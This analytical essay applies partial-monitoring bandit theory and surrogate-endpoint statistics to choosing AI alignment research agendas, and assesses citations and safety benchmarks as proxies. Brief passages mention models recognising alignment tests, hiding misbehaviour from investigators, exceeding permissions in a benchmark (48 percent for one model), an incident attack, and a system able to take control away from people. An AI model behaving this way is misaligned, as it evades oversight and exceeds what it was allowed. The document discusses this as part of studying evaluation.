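Bartók and colleagues study partial monitoring, a class of problems that precisely defines what it means for a payoff to be unobservable. Each problem consists of two tables with a row for every action and a column for every possible world. One lists the loss from each action in each world, and the other lists the signal the learner would see. The learner knows both tables but doesn't know which world it is in, and it sees only the signals, never the losses.

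Suppose a funder can support two research agendas, interpretability and scalable oversight. Only interpretability helps in World 1, and only scalable oversight helps in World 2, but both agendas produce good papers in either world.

| Action | Loss in World 1 | Loss in World 2 | Signal in World 1 | Signal in World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund interpretability | 0 | 1 | good papers | good papers |
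| Fund scalable oversight | 1 | 0 | good papers | good papers |

Suppose the funder's policy gives interpretability n of the T rounds on average. Since the signals are the same in both worlds, n must be the same too. Then

regret in World 1 = T − n

regret in World 2 = n

The regrets in the two worlds add up to T, the number of rounds, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. That means at least 5 over 10 rounds and 500 over 1,000. Tossing a fair coin to choose in every round gives a regret of exactly T/2 on average in both worlds, and no policy can guarantee less.

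A ten-round delay would add at most 10 to the regret over 1,000 rounds if the rewards were random. Joulani and colleagues proved their results for partial monitoring in general, so delay and unobservability are separate obstacles. A learner that can solve a problem without delay can still solve it with a limited one, but removing the delay doesn't help a learner whose signals are useless.

The dispute over RLHF somewhat resembles the two-world example, since each further year of ordinary use is like another round of good papers.

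### Four classes of problem

A learner can sometimes work out which action is best without seeing its losses. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give the example of an apple grower who can either taste or sell each apple. Selling a rotten apple brings a loss of 1, and so does tasting a good one, because it can no longer be sold. The grower learns nothing about the apples that are sold, but tasting some apples shows how common rotten ones are, which is enough to choose between tasting and selling.

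Signals that let the learner work out the differences between losses are generally enough. Theorists distinguish two degrees of this condition. They call two actions neighbors if a small change in how often each world occurs can switch the best choice from one to the other.

- A problem is **globally observable** if, for every pair of neighbors, the learner can estimate the difference between their losses from the signals of all the actions together.
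- It is **locally observable** if the learner can do this using only the two neighbors and any other actions that are just as good when those two are tied for best.

More formally, global observability requires a number v(c, s) for each action c and signal s such that, for every pair of neighbors a and b and in every world,

loss of a − loss of b = the sum, over all actions c, of v(c, the signal from c in that world)

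In the two-agenda example, the left side is −1 in World 1 and +1 in World 2. The right side is the same in both worlds for any choice of v, because the signals are the same. No v satisfies the equation in both worlds, so the problem is not globally observable.

Bartók and colleagues credit Piccolboni and Schindelhauer with proving in 2001 that regret grows in proportion to T whenever global observability fails. Antos and colleagues named four classes of problem and sorted nearly all two-world problems into them. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for every problem with finitely many actions and worlds, even if an opponent can change the world from round to round.

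| Class | Condition | Regret grows like | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | no neighbors, so one action is always at least as good as the rest | 0 | an agenda that helps most in every world |
| Easy | locally observable | T^(1/2) | the orchard |
| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | a spam filter that must pay to learn the right answer |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | T | the two agendas with identical signals |

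Finite problems have no rates between these four. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, showed that the rates for easy and hard problems carry over to problems with infinitely many possible worlds, provided that losses and signals follow a linear pattern. They also cite Lattimore's proof that without such a pattern, every rate from T^(1/2) to T can occur.

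A learner may still be able to rule out many bad options in a "hopeless" problem. One pair of neighbors that it can't compare is enough to put a problem in that class, even if it can compare all the others. The regret may also be small. If two indistinguishable agendas differ by only 0.01 a round, splitting ten rounds evenly between them gives a regret of 0.05. An allocator should therefore consider the size of the loss as well as its growth rate. Di Gennaro and colleagues mention a modified definition of regret under which learners can have useful guarantees even in hopeless problems.

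### An action that reveals the world

The funder could also have a third option, a project that does nothing to make AI safer but reveals which world the funder is in. It might be an experiment that reproduces the relevant conditions on a small scale.

| Action | Loss in World 1 | Loss in World 2 | Signal in World 1 | Signal in World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund interpretability | 0 | 1 | good papers | good papers |
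| Fund scalable oversight | 1 | 0 | good papers | good papers |
| Fund the revealing project | 1 | 1 | "World 1" | "World 2" |

The equation for global observability now has a solution. Setting v to −1 for the signal "World 1", +1 for "World 2" and 0 for every other signal satisfies it in both worlds. The problem is still not locally observable, because when the worlds are equally common, the two agendas tie with an average loss of 0.5 per round, while the revealing project has a loss of 1. Adding the revealing project moves the problem from the "hopeless" class to the "hard" class.

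To see where T^(2/3) comes from, suppose the world varies from round to round and the funder wants to know which agenda is right more often. Spending m rounds on the revealing project costs at most m and gives the frequency of World 1 to within about 1/√m. An error of that size can cost about T/√m over the remaining rounds. The total, m + T/√m, is lowest when m is of the order of T^(2/3). For 1,000 rounds and m = 100 it comes to 200, against the 500 that a funder risks without the project. (If an opponent is choosing the worlds, the funder has to scatter the revealing rounds at random, because an opponent could make the early rounds unrepresentative.)

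If the world never changes, the funder needs only one clear answer. It spends one round on the project and the other nine on the right agenda, for a regret of 1 instead of 5. An unreliable project can also be worthwhile. If its answer is right 80 percent of the time, the expected regret is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Over ten rounds, the project has lower expected regret than a coin toss if it is right more than about 56 percent of the time.

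Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the same problem becomes easy if the revealing action incurs at most half the loss of a wrong choice, and trivial if it incurs no loss.

An allocator who used Thompson sampling or the optimism rule would never fund this project, because both rules select only actions that would be best in some possible world, and the revealing project is not the best in any. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making Algorithms, Regret Bounds and Applications*, note that both rules can fail in partial monitoring for want of the right kind of exploration. They recommend information-directed sampling, in which the learner chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, with the lowest value of

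(expected regret)² / information gained

If the funder thinks the two worlds are equally likely, funding either agenda has an expected regret of 0.5 and yields no information, so the ratio is infinite. The revealing project has a regret of 1 and yields one bit, so its ratio is 1 and the funder chooses it. The usual bandit exploration, trying every promising agenda, would not have shown the funder which world is the real one.

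### When only the final choice matters

Someone might object that regret is the wrong measure, because early grants could be small and perhaps all that matters is which agenda gets most of the resources just before transformative AI. Theorists call this problem best-arm identification. The learner explores for a set number of rounds and then chooses one arm, and only the quality of that arm counts.

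This removes the penalty for exploring, but the learner still needs observations. If rewards are visible, 100 pulls each of two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 leave less than a 2 percent chance that the worse arm looks better. In the two-agenda example without the revealing project, the funder picks interpretability with the same probability in both worlds, whether after 100 rounds or 100,000, so in at least one world the choice is wrong at least half the time. With eight agendas that produce identical signals, the choice is wrong at least seven times in eight in at least one world.

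The objection does strengthen the case for revealing projects, since their lack of direct payoff no longer counts against them. Kirschner and colleagues describe "transductive" bandits, in which the learner explores with one set of actions and makes its real choices from another. Other researchers proposed this setting for best-arm identification. A funder in this position should spend the early rounds on whatever is most informative, even if none of it makes AI safer. Delay also matters less, because results only have to arrive before the final choice, though in the ten-round example they arrive after it.

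### When the worst case is unlikely

The growth rates above are for the worst possible world, and few funders plan only for that. Suppose a funder has good reason to think there is an 80 percent chance that the world is World 1, where interpretability helps. If the world stays fixed over ten rounds, the options compare as follows.

| Policy | Regret in World 1 | Regret in World 2 | Regret this funder expects |
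| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split the rounds evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always fund interpretability | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Fund a perfectly reliable revealing project once, then the right agenda | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This funder is a Bayesian, someone who starts with probabilities and updates them on evidence. If the 80 percent is well founded, always funding interpretability is much better than an even split, even without the revealing project. The objection is therefore correct, and a funder can still make good decisions when payoffs are hidden.

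Sound assumptions about the environment can partly make up for missing feedback. Kirschner and colleagues give an example in which the learner sees the same signal whatever it does. Its regret is zero if it can rule out in advance every environment where the first action isn't best; otherwise, its regret grows in proportion to T in at least one environment. Bartók and colleagues similarly found that restricting the possible environments can reduce the regret of a hard problem from T^(2/3) to about T^(1/2).

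But the Bayesian funder can't learn from identical signals. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two worlds by how many times more likely the signal is in one than in the other. Good papers are equally likely in both, so the odds stay at four to one however many rounds pass. A second funder who started out giving World 1 a 20 percent chance would never change that estimate either. The two would back opposite agendas, and one of them would be wrong in every round.

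The worst case is also a realistic one, in which a funder has no idea which agenda matters. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite a theorem that links worst-case regret to the regret of a Bayesian with the least helpful starting beliefs. In the two-agenda example without a revealing project, those beliefs are 50–50, and every policy has an expected regret of T/2.

Confidence also makes a funder less willing to spend a round on evidence. At 80 percent confidence in interpretability, the revealing project is worth a round because it cuts expected regret from 2 to 1. Above 90 percent, always funding interpretability has an expected regret below 1, so a rational funder would skip the project. If that confidence is mistaken, the funder has skipped the only action that could have corrected it.

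## When a proxy can stand in for the payoff

In the example with identical signals, both agendas produced good papers whichever world the funder was in. Most proxies are more informative. A benchmark score or a reviewer's rating probably has some connection with the value of the research, and an allocator needs to know when that connection is close enough to act on. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a trial that measures survival can take many years. They often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumor size, and hope it can serve as a surrogate for survival.

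### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the measurement is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. To make this usable, Prentice gave two working conditions:

1. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.
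2. The surrogate helps to predict the outcome.

(Molenberghs (2002) notes that these conditions are equivalent to the definition only for yes-or-no measurements.)

Many measurements meet condition 2, but condition 1 is much harder to meet. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumors but sometimes poisons the patient. Patients with small tumors still live longer on average, so tumor size predicts survival. But among patients whose tumors are the same size, those who took the drug die more often. The poisoning affects survival without changing tumor size, so comparing tumor sizes would miss it.

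A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare two blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to be when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a benchmark might rank two interpretability methods correctly but be useless to an allocator choosing between interpretability and scalable oversight, which work in different ways.

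Prentice deliberately asked only whether a treatment has an effect, because a condition about the size of the effect would be harder to apply. An allocator dividing a budget usually needs to know the size too.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate the size of a long-term effect by combining two sets of data. One comes from a recent experiment, in which researchers know who received the treatment and have measured the proxies, but can't yet see the outcome. The other contains past cases with both proxies and outcomes. The calculation has two steps:

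index = average outcome among past cases with the same proxies and background

estimated effect = average index of the treated group − average index of the untreated group

For instance, suppose that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past data, each extra point in mathematics went with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each point in reading with 1 percentage point. The estimated effect of smaller classes on finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

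The estimate is correct on average if three assumptions hold.

- Unconfoundedness: the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, or in ways the researchers can adjust for. Assigning the treatment at random is enough.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxies. This is essentially Prentice's first condition. It can also fail if something unmeasured influences both the proxies and the outcome.
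- Comparability: people with the same proxies and background have the same spread of outcomes in the experiment as in the past data. The past data must also cover the proxy values that occur in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues derive the error that results when surrogacy or comparability fails. In a simple linear case with one proxy, it comes to

true effect − estimated effect = effect that bypasses the proxy + (new link − past link) × effect on the proxy

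where the link is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-point change in the proxy.

Using several proxies can reduce the bypassing effect. An advertiser who counts only clicks will overrate a misleading advertisement, because in the past the people who clicked were mostly interested in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website should correct part of this error. Athey and colleagues make the same point about schools that teach to a single test.

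No analysis of the two datasets alone can show that the three assumptions are false, so researchers have to defend them on other grounds or wait for the real outcomes and compare.

### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues made such a comparison with GAIN, a 1980s program that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside County randomly assigned 5,445 people to the program or a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

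Athey and colleagues set this result aside and tried to predict it from early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They estimated the link between early and later outcomes from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
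| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Six quarters of data were enough to come within 0.3 points. Someone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80 percent, because much of that effect faded. The index accounted for the fading because the past data showed how early employment related to later outcomes.

With the full nine years of data, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of early records, because once they took those records into account, being in the program made no detectable difference to later employment. Comparability failed, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records and background, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The estimate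 was still good, perhaps because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers subtract the untreated group's result from the treated group's, though a change in the link between early records and later employment would not cancel.

The six-quarter data could show whether the program helped only if both assumptions held. Without surrogacy, the data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range was from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise.

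### Nine trials in poorer countries

One success could be luck. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a similar check on nine randomized trials in development economics, which measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan.

The surrogate index usually underestimated the benefit. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the estimates were too low by about 0.05, or roughly half. All ten versions of the method that Bernard and colleagues tried gave estimates that were too low on average, even though the conditions were favorable. They estimated the link from each trial's own control group, which made comparability more likely to hold.

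They suggest two reasons for the shortfall. The proxies probably missed some of the ways the treatments helped. Deworming, for example, might raise income through schooling, which researchers measured, and through social skills, which they didn't. The models' predictions also tended to be too close to the average, which shrank the estimated difference between treated and untreated people. The proxy-based estimates were more precise, though, with standard errors about half the size of those from the real long-term outcomes.

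The bias varied from case to case by about 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as the average effect. That could mislead an allocator about which option is best, whereas halving every estimate would still leave the best option first. The bias averaged −0.016 for simple treatments and −0.093 for those with several parts, but with only 16 treatments, this difference could be due to chance. If research is similar, proxies would undervalue agendas that can help in many different ways.

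Bernard and colleagues also found that the bias was no smaller where the proxies predicted the outcome well. A proxy can predict an outcome very well in general and still miss what a particular treatment changes. An allocator therefore can't validate a benchmark just by showing that it correlates with something important.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That would be risky in medicine, where surrogate estimates tend to be too high. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, trials whose main outcome is a surrogate overestimate health benefits by more than 40 percent.

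### When the proxy improves and more patients die

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case in which treatment improved a proxy but worsened the outcome. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs can suppress the extra beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) described the beats as a risk factor but said nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk.

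The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the proxy had already improved. Researchers then randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo. They stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) reports the deaths over an average of ten months.

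| | Drug | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Suppose past data had linked suppressing extra beats to a death rate 1 percentage point lower (an invented figure). The surrogate index would have predicted a 1-point fall, but the death rate rose by 4.8 points, so the error would have been 5.8 points. Most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers did not know how the drugs caused them.

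*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines what statisticians call a surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Tracking more proxies might not have helped. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonlethal problems, so tracking all of these would have given no warning. The trial revealed the harm because it counted deaths in two randomly assigned groups.

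### Learning from proxies during the wait

Unlike a trial, which usually makes one comparison, a bandit learner chooses repeatedly. If it observes some true payoffs along the way, it can learn how the proxy relates to them and use that relationship in later rounds.

Esposito and colleagues studied a learner that sees one of m possible intermediate results immediately after each pull and the loss itself d rounds later. For research, the intermediate results might be that a project failed its early tests, passed some or passed them all. The loss depends only on the intermediate result, whichever arm produced it, so the model assumes surrogacy from the start. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the best achievable regret over T rounds with K arms is

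√((K + min(m, d)) × T) if the link between intermediate result and loss is stable

√((K + d) × T) if the link can change arbitrarily

With eight arms, three possible early results, a delay of 100 rounds and 10,000 rounds in all, these come to about 332 and 1,039. The larger figure is the same as for a learner that sees no early results. So if the link can change without limit, early results don't help in the worst case, however informative they used to be.

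When the link between intermediate results and losses is stable, the learner saves time by averaging the past losses that followed each intermediate result. Once it has d losses for a result, it uses their average instead of waiting for the next loss. A funder with ten rounds and a ten-round delay would never observe any losses, so a stable link would not help unless the funder already knew it.

A proxy can be useful even if it is badly biased. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) supplement true rewards with a machine-learning model's predictions of them. The predictions may be too high or too low by any amount. For each arm, the learner calculates

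estimate = average true reward − λ × (average prediction for the same pulls − average prediction for a large pool)

where λ is a weight that the learner works out from the data.

Suppose a funder knows the true payoffs of ten finished projects on one agenda, and they average 0.5. An AI reviewer's ratings average 0.9 for these ten projects and 0.8 for a thousand similar ones. The ten were apparently a little better than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate for the agenda is 0.5 − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4. The reviewer's ratings are far too generous, but this raises both averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

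If the correlation between predicted and true rewards is ρ and the pool is large, the variance of the estimate falls to about 1 − ρ² of its value without the predictions. With a correlation of 0.8, 36 true rewards are as informative as 100 would be without the predictions. The method reduces the number of true rewards needed, but it still needs some. Without any, nobody can compute the estimate, measure the reviewer's bias, or calculate ρ.

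### Buying a few true outcomes

If true outcomes are expensive but available, the learner has to decide how many it needs. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, give it a budget of B true outcomes over T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an action, sees a free proxy and then decides whether to pay for the true outcome. With K actions and N candidate policies, its regret relative to the best policy is at most of the order of

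√(K × T × ln N) × (1 + √(T/B))

The factor √(T/B) arises because each observed outcome has to represent T/B rounds. If the learner observes the outcome in one round out of a hundred, chosen at random, the variance of its estimates is about 100 times larger than if it observed every outcome, and the typical error is about √100 = 10 times larger. Lee and Kosorok's learner uses a better rule than random choice to decide which outcomes to observe, but they proved that no learner can avoid this factor in the worst case, apart from logarithmic terms.

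Suppose there are eight agendas and eight policies, and each policy funds a single agenda in every round. The limits for 10,000 rounds are as follows, omitting constants and further logarithmic factors.

| True outcomes bought | Limit on regret |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 816 |
| 1,000 | 1,698 |
| 100 | 4,487 |
| 25 | 8,565 |
| 10 | 13,306, so no guarantee |

Regret can't exceed 10,000 here, so the guarantee is empty if the learner buys fewer than about 18 outcomes. As B approaches zero, √(T/B) grows without bound. Adding rounds doesn't help, because with few purchases the limit on regret grows in proportion to T. The number of purchases needed to avoid an empty guarantee depends mainly on the number of agendas and policies.

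This guarantee holds even if the proxy is worthless, so it requires some true outcomes. An allocator who already knew that surrogacy held and how the proxy was linked to the payoff would not need any. Knowledge of the link and true outcomes can therefore partly substitute for each other, but an allocator who has neither can't rely on any of these results.

Lee and Kosorok also found a use for proxies that can't rank the options. In one of their examples, only one true outcome in 200 helps show which of two actions is better, and the proxy identifies the rounds where this happens. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 100 outcomes, a learner that must decide whether to observe an outcome before seeing the proxy risks a regret of at least 12.5. A learner that sees the proxy first can keep its expected regret to 0.5 or less. An allocator could similarly use cheap test results to choose which projects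 deserve an expensive investigation, without treating the results as a measure of the projects' worth.

### The conditions applied to transformative AI

The surrogate index needs past cases in which people saw both the proxies and the outcome. There are none, because transformative AI has not arrived. In Lee and Kosorok's terms, B is zero as long as the allocator still has grants to make. Someone could borrow a link from another field, such as how well early aircraft tests predicted later accidents. But comparability would then have to hold between aircraft and AI, and nobody could check that.

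Even a link between proxy and payoff estimated from today's AI systems would probably change as systems became more capable. A weak model that behaves well in a test most likely behaves well elsewhere too, whereas a stronger one may recognize the test. The 2026 cybersecurity incident showed signs of this, as the newer models attacked less often but were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Systems with entirely new capabilities also fall outside the range of the past data.

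Surrogacy is doubtful because research can affect the outcome in ways that no proxy measures. Chatbot behavior, as a proxy for the payoff of RLHF, would have missed any effect on investment in AI and on how soon powerful systems arrive. An agenda may also train researchers who later do their best work on something else, or supply an idea that another agenda needs. Some of these effects are good and some are bad, so an allocator can't assume that the proxies merely understate the benefit, as one might for deworming.

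Unconfoundedness is also a problem, because nobody assigns researchers to agendas at random. An agenda with impressive results may simply have attracted better people or more computing power.

These failures can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that each point on the proxy was worth 0.5 units of payoff in past data but is worth only 0.1 for transformative AI.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
| --- | --- | --- |
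| Effect on the proxy | 10 points | 2 points |
| Payoff predicted from the past link | 5 | 1 |
| Actual payoff through the proxy | 1 | 0.2 |
| Payoff that bypasses the proxy | 0 | 3 |
| True payoff | 1 | 3.2 |

The allocator would choose A, although B is worth more than three times as much. The prediction for A is wrong because the link between the proxy and the payoff changed, and this error grows with the agenda's effect on the proxy. Agendas that look best on a proxy are therefore the most exposed to such a change. The prediction for B is wrong mainly because the proxy doesn't measure some of B's payoff.

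An allocator could use judgment to limit these errors. Athey and colleagues show that bounds on how much the link might have changed, or on how large the bypassing effect could be, give a range for the true effect. Suppose the allocator thinks the link lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the bypassing payoff of either agenda lies between −1 and 3. A is then worth between 0 and 8, and B between −0.8 and 4. These ranges overlap too much to settle the choice. Narrower judgments might settle it, but no outcome will arrive in time to correct a mistaken judgment.

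Even without past cases, allocators can learn something from a proxy that does not improve. If an agenda can help only through the proxy and has no effect on it, the agenda's payoff is zero, however the proxy and the payoff are related. This fits Christiano's view that failing an early test is strong evidence against an agenda. The reasoning requires surrogacy for that one agenda, which is easier to defend than surrogacy for all of them. Allocators can use it to justify dropping an agenda but not to rank the ones that remain.

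### The next generation of models

The conditions are much easier to meet if the allocator aims at a nearer-term outcome, such as how often a developer's next model takes harmful actions in its first six months of use. The proxies would then be tests on current models or on the new model before release.

| What the methods need | Transformative AI | Next generation of models |
| --- | --- | --- |
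| Past cases | none | several earlier generations |
| Unconfoundedness | no random assignment | developers can train versions with and without a method, at random |
| Surrogacy | unlikely | plausible for some methods, and partly testable |
| Comparability | unlikely, and not testable in time | plausible over one generation, and testable after release |
| True outcomes to buy | none before the last decision | incident investigations and audits of real use |

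Past cases and true outcomes are available for this target, and developers can ensure unconfoundedness if they are willing to pay for the experiments. Whether surrogacy holds depends on the method. It is most doubtful when developers train a model on material resembling the tests, since scores can then rise without much change in behavior elsewhere, as clicks do for a misleading advertisement. Developers could check for this as Athey and colleagues did in California. They would compare released models with similar test scores to see whether those trained with the method behaved differently.

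Comparability may hold from one generation of models to the next if the change in capability is small. It is still hard to be confident, because there have been few generations. Even thousands of runs of one model count as a single case for judging whether the link between the proxy and the payoff is stable across models. A sudden jump in ability, including the ability to recognize tests, could break a link that had held several times before.

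The bandit results also become useful when true outcomes are available. An automated reviewer could rate every record of a model's work while people thoroughly investigated a small sample, and Ji and colleagues' method would correct for the reviewer's bias. Lee and Kosorok's results suggest using the ratings to decide which records to investigate. The investigations would have to reveal the truth, though. If the model also hid its misbehavior from the investigators, their findings would be another proxy.

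A nearer target, such as the safety of the next model, also leaves out part of what the allocator cares about. An agenda that makes the next model safer but speeds up a race between companies would look entirely good, because the target doesn't include the race.

The behavior of the next generation is only a proxy for how transformative AI turns out. An allocator might hope to link the two by estimating how much of a method's improvement carries over from each generation to the next. If 90 percent carries over each time, about 53 percent (0.9⁶) remains after six generations, but if only 60 percent carries over, less than 5 percent remains. Developers could measure this rate between existing generations, but not in advance for the step to the first system able to take control away from people, which is where Wentworth expects the usual cycle of testing and fixing to fail.

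## Papers, benchmarks and expert opinion as proxies

An allocator deciding on grants this year has papers, benchmark scores and expert opinion to go on. Nobody can yet check these proxies against the outcome of transformative AI, but researchers can check whether they predict nearer outcomes, such as a paper's lasting influence, a released model's behavior or a grant's output. If a proxy predicts even these poorly, an allocator has little reason to trust it for more distant ones.

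### Papers and citations

A published paper shows that somebody finished a piece of work and, if it appeared in a journal or at a conference, that a few reviewers accepted it. Citations show that other researchers found a use for it. Papers and citations appear on every applicant's record, and a funder can count them without understanding the research, which is probably a large part of their appeal.

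Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, used citations to measure research taste, meaning a researcher's judgment about which projects are worth doing. They wanted to know whether AI models could pick good projects before seeing the results. For each paper in their test they fitted a straight line,

citations = a + b × months since publication

and treated b, which they call citation velocity, as the measure of how good the project had been.

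One study started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 then read descriptions of two projects at a time, with the results left out, and chose one. All of them were about equally bad at picking the papers that went on to gather citations fastest, and telling them that only citation velocity mattered made no difference. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often reveal how well the idea worked, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the real one.

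Perhaps these models had poor taste, but the result would look the same if citation velocity depended mostly on things that a project description leaves out, such as the authors' prestige or computing power. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the measure is flawed. They also had no human baseline, so nobody knows whether an experienced researcher would have done better. Every paper in the set had already succeeded, so the test could not measure how well a judge spots ideas that will fail, which is a large part of a funder's job.

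A further difficulty for alignment is that a high citation count is consistent with either a large positive payoff or a large negative one. Mahajan and colleagues thought citation velocity a decent measure of how much a paper speeds up its field, partly because it favors methods that many other researchers can quickly reuse. That is reasonable for tracking AI progress, but an alignment funder cares about how transformative AI turns out, and a method that everyone adopts may make it arrive sooner, before anyone is ready. Critics make this complaint about RLHF, a line of work that other researchers have cited and reused a great deal.

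Other researchers compare ideas with published papers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This seems a sound test of whether AI can anticipate a research community, but it is limited as a guide to what a funder should support, because a proposal that the community should have pursued but didn't would score badly.

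The best evidence on whether early citations predict which work matters later comes from science in general. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined research articles from 2001 across all disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 percent in the long run, but less likely over a short period. They also appeared in less prestigious journals, and their extra citations came from other fields rather than their own.

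A funder with ten six-monthly rounds would see mainly early citations. These would make the novel work look worse than average while the funder was choosing, and the correction would come after the money had been spent. Citations can still be useful for comparing two similar projects within an established agenda, where both papers have the same audience. The delay matters more when one agenda already has a large community that cites its own work and researchers are still trying to start one around the other. Some alignment research, including *TastyBench*, also appears on forums and company blogs, where citation databases may not count it.

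### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers run safety benchmarks on their models and publish the results as evidence that a new model behaves better than the last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A research lead who saw that drop would naturally want to give more resources to whatever produced it.

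A higher score on a safety benchmark may not be the result of alignment research. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of chat models on a range of safety benchmarks and compared their scores with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with capability. On such a benchmark, a developer can build a larger model and report the higher score as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

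An allocator could try to correct for this:

gain from the method = rise in the safety score − rise expected from greater capability

Suppose that among past models each extra point of capability went with 0.8 points on a safety benchmark. A new model is 15 points more capable and scores 14 points higher on safety. Capability alone would predict a rise of 0.8 × 15 = 12 points, which leaves 2 for the new alignment method. (These numbers are invented.)

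Safety gains that come from greater capability are real, but the agenda deserves no credit for them because developers would have made their models more capable anyway. The subtraction can go too far, though. Some alignment methods raise capability scores by making models more helpful, and part of the method's effect is then wrongly subtracted. Training the same model with and without the method would avoid this problem but cost much more.

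*Safetywashing* also points out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random wouldn't correlate with capability or with anything else.

The content of safety benchmarks is also rather narrow. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and classified each by hand, so the resulting counts are approximate.

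| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test only for known risks, defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly on the share of passes and failures | 166 | 79% |
| Use single exchanges with a model, not longer interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Base their definitions or measures on outside frameworks, regulations or standards | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones | 36 | 17% |
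| Look for risks that nobody has anticipated | 2 | 1% |

Relying on single exchanges looks like an especially serious weakness after the July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5, because a benchmark of separate questions would have recorded the model's good answers and missed the attack.

Yu and colleagues describe many benchmarks as proxies of proxies. The designers first turn an idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number, and something can go missing at either step. Even when nothing has, a score may be hard to interpret. They suggest combining the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with how common those requests are in real use:

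expected frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

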